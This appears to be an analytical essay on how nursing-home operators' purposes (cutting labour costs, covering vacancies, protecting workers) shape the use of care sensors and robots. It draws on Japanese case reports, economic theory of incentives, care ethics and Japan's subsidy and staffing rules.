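# How the deployer's purpose shapes the priorities of AI care systems in practice

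## Who chooses, pays for and lives with a care system

Care systems are the robots, sensors and software that organisations use in looking after people who are old, ill or disabled. In a nursing home, workers use them to help lift, check on, talk to or write notes about residents. The deployer, which may be a nursing home operator, an insurer or a public agency, usually picks the system, pays for it and decides how it runs. Its reasons for buying may differ from a resident's. How far do those reasons determine whether the system, in daily use, serves the resident's safety, dignity and need for company, the staff's health, or the deployer's interest in lower costs? Most of the evidence comes from Japan, because its government has subsidised care robots for over a decade.

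### One sensor under a mattress

Nemuri SCAN (*nemuri* is Japanese for sleep) is a thin sensor sheet that lies under a mattress. Paramount Bed's device document *眠りSCAN（NN-1310）* (2018) explains that turning over, breathing and the pulse cause vibrations, which the sensor converts into a voltage. The system uses this signal to determine whether the person is asleep, awake, sitting up or out of bed, and sends alerts to a staff-room computer or a worker's phone.

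Paramount Bed wants to sell sensors, and it promises buyers both efficiency and better sleep on its product page, *Nemuri SCAN*. According to the Government of Japan's *Sleep Scanning* (2021), a magazine article that relies on the company's account, Paramount Bed had sold 55,000 sensors by September 2020 and had fitted them in all of the roughly 18,000 nursing-home rooms run by the insurance group Sompo Holdings. The company also has a use for the data. If residents consent, the system collects data on their sleep, diet, medication and activities. The plan was to share this data with universities, medical organisations and companies, partly to develop supplements and exercise programmes.

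Shizuoka City's *介護現場DX推進事業 業務報告資料*, a report on the city's project to digitise care work, describes what one operator wanted from its sensors. The home had just installed them and asked for help working out how to use them. It had about one sudden death a year and wanted to notice sooner. Its rounds also woke people, since a worker has to lean close to a sleeper's face to check for breath. The report recommends, as a model, moving from hourly to two-hourly rounds, but keeping hourly checks for residents who are dying, feverish, restless or likely to fall. The final goal is to end rounds for anyone whose safety the sensor can confirm. That goal is hard to reconcile with Paramount Bed's warning in the 2018 document that the device assesses sleep and cannot serve as a life-critical monitor, for example for pauses in breathing.

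For night staff, the sensor mainly relieves worry. In some facilities one person covers everything from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. Nagasaki Prefecture's *介護ロボットの導入効果事例* (2021), a collection of case reports on care robots, describes a 50-bed home where night staff feared that a resident was awake or about to fall. They made extra rounds that nobody had called for and never got a proper break. After installing sensors, the home reported fewer room visits, better breaks and fewer resignations.

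Sensors can also cause the strain. Friend, a 100-bed facility in Ehime prefecture, counted the calls from its existing mats and bed sensors and reported the results in *生産性向上への取り組みから見えてきたもの* (2025). Fourteen residents' devices set off between 31 and 59 calls a night, with up to ten in an hour. Staff reported that the risk of falls had gone down but that they had become more anxious. Friend then used a prefectural subsidy to buy newer sensors and cameras, which let workers look at a screen before walking to a resident. They made about 16% fewer visits than there were calls. Bedside incidents did not become rarer, though the trial lasted only a few weeks and coincided with a coronavirus outbreak.

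The resident's wishes are the hardest to establish. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* (Van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters, 2025) reviewed 31 studies from nursing homes and similar settings. Twenty of them covered residents, and 17 of those relied wholly or partly on other people, mostly nursing staff, to speak for the residents. Residents who spoke for themselves valued knowing that someone would come, but they feared that devices would replace human contact. They objected most to cameras.

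*Highlighting person-centredness in technology supported care within nursing homes* (Noordam, Nierse and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of deciding on sensors in Dutch homes. One organisation put a camera-based sensor on the ceiling of every room as standard equipment. An adviser there compared it to the colour of the walls, and a relative recalled, "They only asked me whether I agreed." In another case, the care team chose a bed sensor for particular residents who slept badly, which tied the device to a person's need. After the study, that location put the sensor on every bed.

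### The Japanese setting

Japan has had public long-term care insurance since 2000. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how it shapes nursing homes' choices. The government fixes the price of covered care, so homes compete on location, convenience and reputation. The two main types are special nursing homes, where people usually stay until they die, and geriatric health facilities such as Friend, which offer some months of rehabilitation. Both are non-profit by law. Average occupancy is about 97% in special nursing homes and 90% in geriatric health facilities.

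A full care home with fixed prices has little room to raise its income, so its main way to improve its finances is to cut costs. *Deficits Reported at Nearly 40 Pct of Care Facilities in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports a ministry survey in which special nursing homes had an average profit margin of 0.7% in fiscal 2025, half the previous year's. A non-profit operator may therefore need to save labour to stay open.

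The law requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). Most homes employ more. Eggleston and colleagues found 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse in special nursing homes and 1.5 in health facilities in 2017, counting part-time and full-time workers equally. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's policy slides *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026) give 2.0 and 2.2, and part-time work probably explains much of the difference. On either count, the average home could cut some staff and still meet the requirement, even without the relaxed standard that some homes can now apply for. The ratio also covers all the care workers and nurses a home employs, not just those on duty at night.

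Hiring is difficult partly because the pay is low. Care workers earned 303,000 yen a month in 2024, including bonuses, compared with 386,000 across all industries, according to the ministry's *介護人材確保に向けた処遇改善等の課題* (2025). The government raised care fees by 1.95% in fiscal 2026 to lift wages, but welfare workers as a whole still earned about 80,000 yen a month less than average, according to the newspaper Fukushi Shimbun's *６％以上の大幅引き上げを* (2026).

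The policy is based on prefectures' estimate that Japan will need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, 570,000 more than the 2.15 million it had in 2022. The 570,000 is the growth in the workforce required, calculated from municipalities' forecasts of how much care people will use. The ministry sometimes calls it a shortage, but it is not a count of vacant posts.

### What the machines are

The ministry's care technology category covers 16 types of device, from toilets to walking aids. Officials have often called such devices robots. Under the economy ministry's definition, a robot must sense, decide and act physically. A bed sensor meets the last condition only if an alert counts as an action.

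Monitoring devices alert staff when a resident moves, gets up or may need help. A mat that rings when stepped on contains no AI, and the sensor beds at Friend only register shifts in weight. Nemuri SCAN combines simple hardware with software that classifies sleep. Its maker, Paramount Bed, describes notification limits but no system that learns. The Dutch ceiling sensor does use AI, because it needs computer vision to detect possible falls in camera images.

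Transfer aids help move a person, say from bed to wheelchair. Some are powered supports that the worker wears, while others stand on the floor and share the lifting. They are mostly frames and motors. Communication robots, which talk with residents or comfort them, vary more. A robot animal that responds to stroking can run on fixed rules, but one that holds a conversation needs speech recognition and some form of language model. Care-record software stores notes and passes them between staff. Most of it is an ordinary database, but the ministry's plans include trials of versions that use AI.

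Much of the evidence on "care robots" concerns sensors and motors. Eggleston and colleagues note that most robots in 2017 did only one task, and that AI-enabled monitoring and software for organising care work spread later. Evidence about who buys a device and who sets it up should still apply to AI systems, since neither depends on how sophisticated the device is. Evidence about accuracy or workload applies less well. AI also moves some choices into the software, which may now determine which movements need a nurse's attention.

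### Three purposes for the same machine

An operator may buy a machine to cut its wage bill, to cope with posts it cannot fill, or to protect its workers from injury. Official writing tends not to separate these purposes. The foreword to the ministry's casebook *介護ロボット導入活用事例集2021* (2022) gives staff shortages and workers' back pain in a single phrase as the reason for high hopes for technology. However, the Association for Technical Aids (テクノエイド協会), which advises facilities on monitoring sensors, tells them to make their purpose clear.

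An operator that wants to cut its wage bill has to pay for fewer staff hours per resident. With bed sensors, the obvious way to do this is to assign more residents to each night worker. The health ministry has estimated how many more residents one night worker in a special nursing home could cover if every bed had a sensor. Such an operator needs the sensors to raise few alarms, because one worker has to answer them all.

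On a given night, a home coping with unfilled posts looks the same as one cutting wages, with few workers and many beds, but its budget still includes the money for the missing worker. Mizokawa (2026), in *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について*, reports that 64.0% of the special nursing homes that answered a survey were short of staff, by 5.5 people on average. The two purposes differ in what the home does when a suitable applicant turns up. Friend planned to add a fourth night worker as soon as it could recruit one, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to cut wages. The distinction can blur, though, because a home that has managed for two years with a vacancy and a set of sensors may stop advertising the post.

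Protecting workers from injury is a separate purpose from saving time, and a machine bought for it can succeed even if it is slower than working by hand. At Friend, 77% of the staff had back pain. Nearly a third of the care workers on one floor admitted to working bent over low beds because cranking them up by hand was a nuisance. After electric beds replaced the manual ones, 88% of care workers said they adjusted the height more often, and the same share felt less pain.

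Deployers can use transfer aids for very different purposes. The ministry presents the aids as a way to ease the burden on workers, but the result it reports is that one worker can do what took two, with nine minutes less spent moving the resident per toilet visit. A deployer that wants to protect workers' backs can keep the second worker, which makes the lift easier for both. If the deployer wants to cut hours instead, the second worker goes elsewhere, and the remaining worker has to steady the resident, run the machine and offer whatever reassurance there is time for.

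### Five signs of whose interests a system serves

An operator's stated purpose is weak evidence of its priorities, since almost every buyer mentions both staff and residents. Outsiders can more easily check what the operator buys and measures, how it configures the system, how the saved time is used, and who can stop using the system.

An operator's purchases show which problems it thought worth spending money on, but only imperfectly, because subsidies steer operators towards whatever the government will help pay for. Friend started from a staff questionnaire, in which care workers complained most about night-time calls and back pain, and it bought sixteen sensor beds, five sheet sensors and five cameras. The list might have been different if Friend had asked residents what spoiled their nights.

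An operator can only manage what it measures. Friend measured some things that residents would care about, such as the rate of soiling incidents, which fell from 22.4% to 13.5%. Staff thought one reason was that the devices got them to the room more reliably, so this benefit came from visiting, while the project's headline result was visits avoided. To find out whether the sensors had made things easier for residents, Friend asked nurses and care workers.

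Settings are less visible and may matter more. A more sensitive alarm catches more people on their way out of bed and misses fewer falls, but it causes more broken sleep and wasted walks. Friend's beds allow a separate level for each resident, and one nurse complained that the sheet sensors ring without end if nobody manages the settings. In the Dutch home with the ceiling sensor, staff had to reset the alarms for every resident after each night, which they called "not workable". Under those conditions, staff are likely to leave the factory default in place. Fear of blame can also lead to more sensitive settings. Van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues found that nursing staff ranked residents' safety above their freedom, possibly because they expected to answer for any accident, and that managers saw the data as a defence against families' claims of negligence.

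The ministry wants the time saved to go into shorter overtime, more leave, training and time with residents. These uses compete with one another and with employing fewer people. Friend hoped that its staff would have more time for residents, but it counted avoided visits and did not record what workers did instead. Skipping a night round benefits a resident who sleeps soundly, but it may deprive a lonely resident who is awake of the only person they would have seen that night.

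Care organisations have far more power to stop a monitoring system than the residents who live with it. The Dutch organisation that had installed the ceiling sensor in every room discontinued it after an internal evaluation. A resident there could only object, saying "I simply don't want you to switch that camera on," as a nurse recalled to Noordam and colleagues. *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* reports that a worker knew of someone who had got round the monitoring by hanging a cap over the camera, although staff also described residents who preferred a camera to a person walking in. Formal consent offers less protection than it seems to. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention Among Staff, Patients, Residents* (2026), a review of research in hospitals and aged care, found that hospitals differed on whether they needed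 consent from the patient or family at all, and that the patients eligible for monitoring generally could not give informed consent themselves. The fact that such a person has lived with a sensor for years is not evidence that it suits them.

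## What economics and care ethics predict

Friend, the health facility in Ehime, counted the visits its night staff avoided but not how staff used the time saved. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what tends to happen when an organisation can measure one part of a job but not another. For example, teachers paid by test scores have a reason to drill the basic skills tested and to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

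### When only some of the work counts

In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer can measure the result of t₁, with some error, but learns nothing about t₂. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus, α, for each unit of the measured result. Effort is tiring, and in the simplest version how tiring it is depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Another unit of effort then earns the worker α on the measured task and nothing on the other, so with any bonus above zero, the worker puts all their effort into the measured task.

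Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to pay no bonus. They assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so someone on a fixed wage still makes a moderate effort and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. They prove that a fixed wage beats any bonus when the unmeasured task is essential, as courtesy and attention to detail may be for a builder working in someone's home.

The result changes if one task makes the other easier. In a more general version, the best bonus depends on B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much more tiring it becomes as the worker does more of the measured task. The bonus should shrink, possibly below zero, if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and grow if they help each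 other (C₁₂ is negative).

One care task often does make another easier. A worker who is washing a resident can talk with her in almost no extra time, so a home that counts baths but not conversation still gets some conversation. If a machine takes over the washing, conversation needs separate time, which competes with the tasks the home counts.

The same reasoning applies between the home and whoever pays it, so it matters what Japan's performance targets measure. Software is a more extreme case. A care worker on a fixed wage may sit with a frightened resident because she wants to, but a monitoring system sends only the alerts specified in its settings, and loneliness doesn't trigger any of them.

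Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from businesses such as fast-food chains. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus on sales or profit, perhaps because a bonus would have led them to neglect the long-term value of the business. A care worker on an hourly wage has no bonus either, so the theory applies to her only if managers give her another incentive to do the measured work, such as praise, blame or promotion.

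The model also implies that a home could protect the uncounted work by making it a separate job. The home could pay one night worker to answer the sensors and another only to keep residents company. But the companion's job would be the easiest to cut, because cutting it would not worsen any figure on the manager's screen.

### Cutting what the contract leaves out

The home also decides how many workers it employs. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, study when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. Their argument depends on contracts being incomplete, meaning that nobody can write down everything the buyer wants. They note that regulation can be seen as such a contract, so the reasoning extends to a nursing home that operates under official prices and rules.

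The manager in their model can work on cutting costs or on improving quality. Cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the contract is too vague to forbid this. Each unit of effort costs one unit, so from society's point of view the manager should stop cutting when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where the last unit of effort saves just enough to cover its own cost and the harm to quality. A private contractor keeps the savings and bears none of the harm, so he keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1, which is too far. He also does too little to improve quality, because he has to bargain with the government for any extra payment and expects to keep only half the benefit.

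A public employee needs approval for any change, which prevents excessive cost-cutting but gives the employee little reason to improve anything. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality may be higher or lower.

A nursing home with fixed prices has even less financial reason to improve than this contractor. It cannot charge more when residents sleep better, so it earns nothing from an improvement unless the fee schedule pays extra for it, but it keeps any money it saves. Competition could correct this if residents could judge quality and move elsewhere. Hart and colleagues doubt that patients can judge quality well in health care, and a home with a waiting list can quickly refill the bed of anyone who leaves.

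Their evidence comes mainly from prisons, whose occupants cannot leave either. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators played down the difference because the prisons may have reported injuries differently. Hart and colleagues found the contracts especially vague about the use of force and staff quality, and staff quality is just as hard to specify in a nursing home.

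Japan's main types of nursing home are non-profit, so no owner can keep the savings from cutting costs. This weakens the motive to cut costs but does not remove it when margins are thin. The legal staffing ratio puts one aspect of quality into the contract, but at a level below what most homes provide.

Homes also compete for workers, who can leave much more easily than residents. If a saving makes the job unbearable, replacing the staff who resign may cost more than the home saved. Homes should therefore favour machines that staff like, even if residents are indifferent to them. This prediction is more specific than saying that homes will cut wherever they can, and it would explain why an operator short of money might still buy machines that protect its workers' backs.

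### One alarm, two settings

This invented example shows how a single setting can make a system reflect its deployer's priorities. Over ten nights, a home's residents have 100 real needs, such as a fall or an urgent trip to the toilet. The home can make its sensors sensitive or strict. Each detected need produces one alert, and each alert takes five minutes of staff time.

| Setting | Alerts | Needs detected | Needless alerts | Needs missed | Staff minutes |
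|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 300 | 95 | 205 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Strict | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 500 |

Let V be the number of staff minutes the deployer would give up to avoid one missed need. The total burden in staff minutes is then 1,500 + 5V for the sensitive setting and 500 + 20V for the strict one, so the strict setting's total is lower when V is below about 67 minutes. With the same software, a deployer thinking of broken hips would put V at many hours and choose the sensitive setting, while one thinking of wet sheets that the morning shift can change might choose the strict setting.

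At the average pay of a Japanese care worker, and assuming 160 hours a month, 67 minutes of work cost about 2,100 yen. But the home pays its night worker whether or not an alarm rings, so how much a minute matters depends on what else she has to do. The sensitive setting takes up 150 minutes of her night, which may be manageable in an eleven-hour shift. If the operator gives her twice as many residents, it takes five hours. The strict setting then starts to seem sensible, even though each resident's needs are the same as before.

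Residents may also want a strict setting, so its use does not prove that the deployer is cutting costs. The setting spares them 185 needless visits but misses 15 more needs. A light sleeper who would rather have one need missed than be disturbed about a dozen times for nothing would choose it. So it matters who chose the setting, and whether they chose it for a particular resident or for the whole floor.

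### Where workers are scarce

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's models of automation allow a more hopeful prediction. In these models, production is a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it. But it may also make the service cheaper, which increases demand for the remaining human tasks, and new tasks may appear that only people can do. Employment can rise or fall, depending on whether these gains outweigh the displacement. The worst case for workers is a machine only slightly better than the people it replaces, because it takes their tasks without making the service much cheaper.

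Suppose sensors save each of eight workers an hour a day. The home gains eight hours, or one full shift. If all its posts are filled, it can employ one fewer person. If it is one worker short, it can cover the gap without asking anyone to work overtime. Or it can keep everyone and give each worker an extra hour with residents. Where labour is scarce, there may be nobody to dismiss, and the sensors do work that staff were rushing or leaving undone.

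Fixed prices weaken part of this argument. A home that provides care more cheaply cannot lower its price to attract more residents, and a full home has no room for them. Demand can grow only if the home has beds it closed for lack of staff. Reopening those beds would leave each worker with more residents, which could be worse for the people already living there but much better for someone on the waiting list.

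The task-based models also leave open what the freed workers will do, which may include resetting alarms and charging batteries. Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory is mainly about how much work remains for people, a question Eggleston and colleagues have examined in Japanese staffing data. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is about where effort goes. Both could be right about the same care home, which might keep all its staff while they spend less and less time on work it does not measure.

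### Human contact and whose benefit counts

Sparrow and Sparrow (*In the hands of machines?*, 2006) are much more pessimistic about what homes will do with the time. They see little to object to if robots help existing staff give better care, but they expect homes to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intended. Staffing made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, which had few ways to raise their income.

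Sparrow and Sparrow's ethical objection is that practical help and company often come from the same person. For some frail people, the only regular visitors are the people who wash them and clean their rooms. A cleaner may ask where a resident wants her chair, and by putting it there she shows that the resident's wishes count. A robot could put the chair in the same place, but they argue that this would not give the resident the same recognition. They accept machines that help staff lift people or carry trays, provided the home does not cut staff hours as a result.

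Their fear that robots will replace staff is in some tension with their doubt that robots can undercut workers who earn so little. The fear therefore applies better to a cheap bed sensor than to an expensive humanoid. They were also sceptical about what robots would be able to do, and Sparrow's later *Robots in aged care* concedes that such pessimism may turn out to be wrong. Their argument about costs does not depend on that pessimism, and more capable robots would strengthen it because they could replace more of the staff.

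Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, share the concern about contact. They cite a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This suggests that loneliness may contribute to the disease, though its early stages might also make people lonelier. But they are less inclined to treat human care as the safe option. They quote a woman who found her husband close to tears in hospital after he had spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle, and whose nurse told her not to worry because staff would have changed the sheets.

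A robotic wheelchair that he could have summoned without help might have spared him this. Sharkey and Sharkey write that much depends on who controls the robot and whether its purpose is to help the older person or to cut costs and make the carers' work easier. They suggest that some people might even prefer a machine's help with intimate tasks such as using the toilet.

Their best example is a smart home that Orpwood and colleagues built for one man with dementia. It turned off the cooker if he left it on, but he could override this. If he went to the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and it alerted staff only if he went out anyway. He slept better and his continence improved. The designers had kept detailed records of his behaviour and consulted his daughter and care workers at length. A home with fifty residents would have to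 pay for that work fifty times, and a deployer that wanted to save labour would be the least likely to do so.

The capabilities approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is a way to assess people's lives by what they are really able to do and be. By this standard, a robot is good for a resident if it widens her options, for example by letting her go to the garden without waiting for help. She need not use every option, so a home with a robot seal should let her ignore it. Under this approach, robots are also better compared with the care that homes actually provide than with an ideal of human care that many homes without robots fail to reach.

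Under the capability approach, satisfaction surveys are also suspect, because people adapt to having little. Nussbaum describes malnourished women who reported that their health was good. A resident who says she is content with fewer visits may have stopped expecting any. The approach also judges the same machine differently depending on how the deployer uses it. A walking aid expands what a resident can do if staff let her go where she likes, but does much less for her if she may use it only in the corridor during exercise hour.

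### Designing for care, selling to a deployer

Van Wynsberghe (2013), in *Designing Robots for Care*, proposes care-centred value-sensitive design, a method for building the right values into a robot before it reaches the home. It draws on four values from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. In the steps set out in Van Wynsberghe's slides, *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, the designer describes how a care practice expresses these values now, then what the robot can do, and finally how the practice would express them with the robot present. Lifting a patient, for instance, also gives a nurse a chance to see how the patient is feeling, and a lifting robot could take that chance away.

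The method assumes that technology is not morally neutral, which Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, trace to the idea that software promotes some values and demotes others. The alarm example supports only part of that idea, because the designer decides which settings exist, but the deployer's choice among them determines whether the system gives more weight to avoiding missed needs or to saving staff time.

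In *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024) argue that design alone cannot correct care workers' working conditions. They discuss van Wynsberghe's imagined "wee-bot", which collects urine samples from cancer patients. The samples contain toxins, and nurses without the time or resources to handle them safely collect them anyway because they care about their patients. The robot would remove that danger, but the employer could then claim to have looked after its nurses while leaving them as overworked as before. Tronto calls this kind of excuse "privileged irresponsibility", in which people avoid their share of care by pointing to something else they have contributed.

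This is a real risk, but Liedo and colleagues do not show how common it is. The wee-bot would protect nurses from toxins even if the employer bought it for the wrong reasons. The benefits of good design seem most likely to survive when they come from simply using the machine. They are more fragile when they depend on what the deployer does with the time saved, which no designer controls. Ethicists may have paid too little attention to deployers' decisions of this kind. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, argue that research on care robots has concentrated on the user and the robot and neglected the wider setting.

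Better detection also makes a deployer's priorities matter less. Suppose an improved sensor missed only five needs and gave 120 alerts instead of 300. Its total would be 600 + 5V minutes. The original strict setting would have a lower total only if the deployer valued a missed need at less than about seven minutes, so almost any deployer would choose the improved sensor. Designers could also set a minimum sensitivity or give residents an override like the one on the cooker.

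But the deployer is also the customer. If a manufacturer rules out the strict setting, a deployer that wants it can buy from someone else, unless a regulator or insurer requires the same limit of every product. There is little evidence of how well van Wynsberghe's method works in practice. According to *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024), no known empirical study had followed it. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, has since tried to turn it into a working method for robotics, but it is still unclear what a deployer would do with the result.

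### Telling the predictions apart

Since a fall in staff numbers fits both predictions, it is more informative to watch what a home does when it has a choice.

| What to observe | If the deployer mainly wants to save labour cost | If machines free scarce workers for other care |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable person applies for a vacant post | The home closes the post or leaves it empty | The home hires them |
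| Paid staff hours per resident, once hiring gets easier | Fall or stay low | Recover |
| Time with residents beyond physical tasks | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
| Alarm settings when each worker gets more beds | Become stricter across the floor | Still follow each resident's needs |

The multitask problem needs a separate test, since it can arise even when no jobs are lost. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that the outcomes a home measures, such as falls or response times, will improve while others stagnate or get worse. Researchers would need to measure some outcomes the home does not report, such as how long residents go without a conversation, before and after the machines arrive. They would also need to compare these homes with similar ones that have no machines, because homes that buy them may already be better run or shorter of staff.

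Missed needs are especially hard to count. An alarm log records the alerts that staff answered or ignored, but not the times when a resident needed help and the sensor didn't send an alert. Someone has to find those by watching independently for a few nights or asking the residents in the morning.

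## What Japan's subsidies and staffing rules reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning also applies to what the Japanese government pays nursing homes for. An operator with thin margins will notice what earns a subsidy, an extra fee or an exemption, and the conditions for getting one can affect how the operator uses a machine.

### From sore backs to saved time

By 2013 the health and economy ministries had agreed on a short list of care robots they wanted companies to develop. The list covered robots for lifting people, helping them walk or use the toilet, and watching over residents with dementia. The economy ministry has mainly supported development, while the health ministry has arranged trials in care homes.

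The government's 2015 Robot Strategy set a goal that, by 2020, care workers who used robots would no longer have to do lifting that put them at high risk of back pain. Purchase subsidies also began in fiscal 2015, through a fund that the prefectures administer. Information technology projects soon outnumbered robot projects. According to the health ministry's 2026 slides, the fund supported 1,813 robot projects and 195 information technology projects in fiscal 2019. In fiscal 2022, it supported 2,930 robot projects and 5,075 information technology projects.

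The two ministries widened the list in June 2024, adding devices for rehabilitation exercises, for meals and nutrition, and for people with dementia. Subsidies have followed the new list since fiscal 2025, under the name "care technology" instead of "care robots". A home that wants a subsidy usually picks a product from the Association for Technical Aids' catalogue. Manufacturers apply to be listed and pay a yearly fee, and a committee of outside experts decides which products qualify. The committee can reassess a product if doubts arise about its safety or effectiveness.

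In 2026 the government added a target of 10 million AI robots across the whole economy by 2040. For care homes, the health ministry expects the first advances to come by about 2030, in serving meals, cleaning rooms and recording data. Robots that lift, bathe or help people on the toilet would take longer, because they have to handle many different bodies safely. Sparrow and Sparrow saw cleaning as valuable partly because the resident was there, but one of the technical problems the ministry lists for cleaning robots is detecting whether the resident is in the room or asleep.

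### What a home agrees to in return for a subsidy

The ordinary subsidy pays up to 1 million yen towards each transfer or bathing aid and up to 300,000 yen towards most other devices. Every applicant must submit a plan for improving its work, get outside advice or training, and report the results for a period. The prefecture then covers at least half the cost.

The subsidy covers at least three quarters of the cost if the operator accepts further conditions. The operator must make its existing staffing more efficient, plan steps to maintain or improve care or to lighten the staff's work, and state in its report that any financial gain will go into wages. A residential home also needs a committee on safety, quality and workload.

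The staffing condition is vague, and the ministry's summary of the terms doesn't include a number. A home could meet the condition by cutting a post, but presumably also by moving a worker from a quiet hour to a busy one or by hiring an assistant to make the beds. The wage condition weakens the motive to cut costs that Hart and colleagues describe, but it applies only if the home's finances improve, and it doesn't entitle residents to any of the gain.

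Suppose a home buys 60 sensors at an invented price of 200,000 yen each, or 12 million yen in total. It would pay 6 million yen at the lower subsidy rate and 3 million at the higher one. Accepting the extra conditions would therefore save it 3 million yen, about ten months of a care worker's average pay. Few operators with a margin below 1% would turn that down, whatever they had planned to do with their staff.

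The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 is even more generous. It provides 22 billion yen for technology, cooperation between operators and advice, and the home pays only a fifth of the cost of its devices, or 2.4 million yen in this example. Most of the money goes to monitors, intercoms and record software, because the ministry considers their savings in working time confirmed. Under the 2015 Robot Strategy, a transfer aid that spared a worker's back would have been a success even if it took longer than lifting by hand. Such an aid still qualifies for the ordinary subsidy, but it has no claim to priority in the new budget.

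The same package contained a much larger sum, 192 billion yen, for wages and working conditions. For six months it funded a rise of 10,000 yen a month for care staff, and another 5,000 yen for care workers whose employers were working on productivity or cooperation. Care staff therefore shared their employers' interest in productivity plans.

When an online system for exchanging care plans became free to use, the share of providers with a licence rose from 5.3% to 9.3% in six months. The ministry then made joining it a condition of the wage support, and the share rose from 10.2% to 45.1% between December 2025 and May 2026. Providers may also have been preparing for the fee revision of June 2026, which requires proof that they exchange data. Tying the system to money for wages and fees seems to have raised the share far more than making it free did, although having a licence doesn't prove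 that a provider uses the system.

### The two productivity add-ons

A subsidy ends once the home has its machine, but an add-on payment continues for as long as the home meets the conditions. The government created two of these add-ons in fiscal 2024, worth 10 and 100 units a month for each resident. A unit is worth about 10 yen, or slightly more in expensive cities. The health ministry's March 2024 notice sets out the conditions.

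| | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Monitors, intercoms or record software | All three, with monitors in every room and intercoms for all care workers on a shift |
| Division of work | No specific requirement | Clear roles, for example assistants who clean and prepare meals |
| Results needed to qualify | None | Residents' scores no lower, working hours and overtime shorter, paid leave no lower |
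| Data each year | Residents' wellbeing and functioning, working hours, paid leave | The same, plus staff stress and motivation and a time study |

Both add-ons require a committee that includes care workers and meets at least every three months. The committee must check whether residents' condition has worsened since the monitors were installed, study accidents and near misses, and consider keeping regular rounds for residents at particular risk. A home that installs monitors must explain them to the resident or family and obtain consent, and it may switch a monitor off if they wish. On paper, these rules give residents more say than people had in the Dutch home with a sensor on every ceiling.

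Homes use the WHO-5, a World Health Organization wellbeing scale, to find out how residents are doing. Residents rate how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woke up rested, and had days with things that interested them. Each of the five answers scores from 0 to 5, for a total out of 25. The scale suits the purpose fairly well, since a resident who sleeps through because nobody opens the door might score higher on waking rested, while one who misses the night worker's visits might score lower on feeling calm.

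But the home needs to survey only about five residents, and it may give preference to those who can answer for themselves. In a home of 60, that leaves out about 55 people, probably including most of those with advanced dementia, who are least able to complain. If a resident's score falls for a reason clearly unrelated to the changes, the home may exclude that person. A home that has no scores from before the machines arrived can interview residents who lived there at the time, and its committee can then confirm that the devices did no harm.

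To qualify for the 100-unit add-on, a home must shorten its staff's working hours without leaving residents worse off. If sensors saved every worker half an hour a day and the workers spent all of it sitting with residents, the home would not qualify, even if the residents' scores rose. Under the same notice, homes should put the time they save first into the quality of care and into lightening the staff's work, but a home that wants the larger payment must also use some of it to shorten working hours.

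For the add-on, a home reports average hours per care worker, normally comparing the same people before and after. If it cut a job and spread the work among the remaining staff, their hours would probably rise and it could lose the payment, so the add-on doesn't simply reward cutting jobs. The workers who stay should benefit most, although those paid by the hour may not welcome shorter hours.

The time study comes closest to measuring what theory suggests will suffer. For five days, several workers on the day and night shifts record how they spend each ten-minute block, choosing from 24 activities. These include communicating with residents, checking monitors, and charging, adjusting or putting away machines. A home could use the records to see whether maintenance was taking time away from conversation.

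The form sent to the ministry, however, combines the activities into four groups: direct care, indirect work, spare time for sudden needs, and breaks and other time. Conversation counts as direct care, along with washing, feeding and help using the toilet. A home could halve the time its workers spend talking with residents and report no change, as long as they spent the difference on other direct care. The study also does not affect whether a home first qualifies. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory therefore implies that a home will take more care over its working hours than over its conversations with residents.

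Meeting all these conditions takes some effort. *令和8年度 生産性向上伴走支援事業 集合研修１* (NTTデータ経営研究所, 2026), training slides for a Saitama Prefecture scheme, describes four training sessions and five adviser visits for each of ten providers that want the larger add-on. Only about 2.5% of eligible providers claimed that add-on in May 2025.

### Fewer staff by day and by night

Since fiscal 2024, some private care homes have been able to apply for a lower staffing standard. These are mainly fee-charging homes that provide care under the public insurance. Approved homes need 0.9 full-time equivalent staff, instead of one, for every three residents who need care. Special nursing homes and geriatric health facilities must still meet the ordinary standard.

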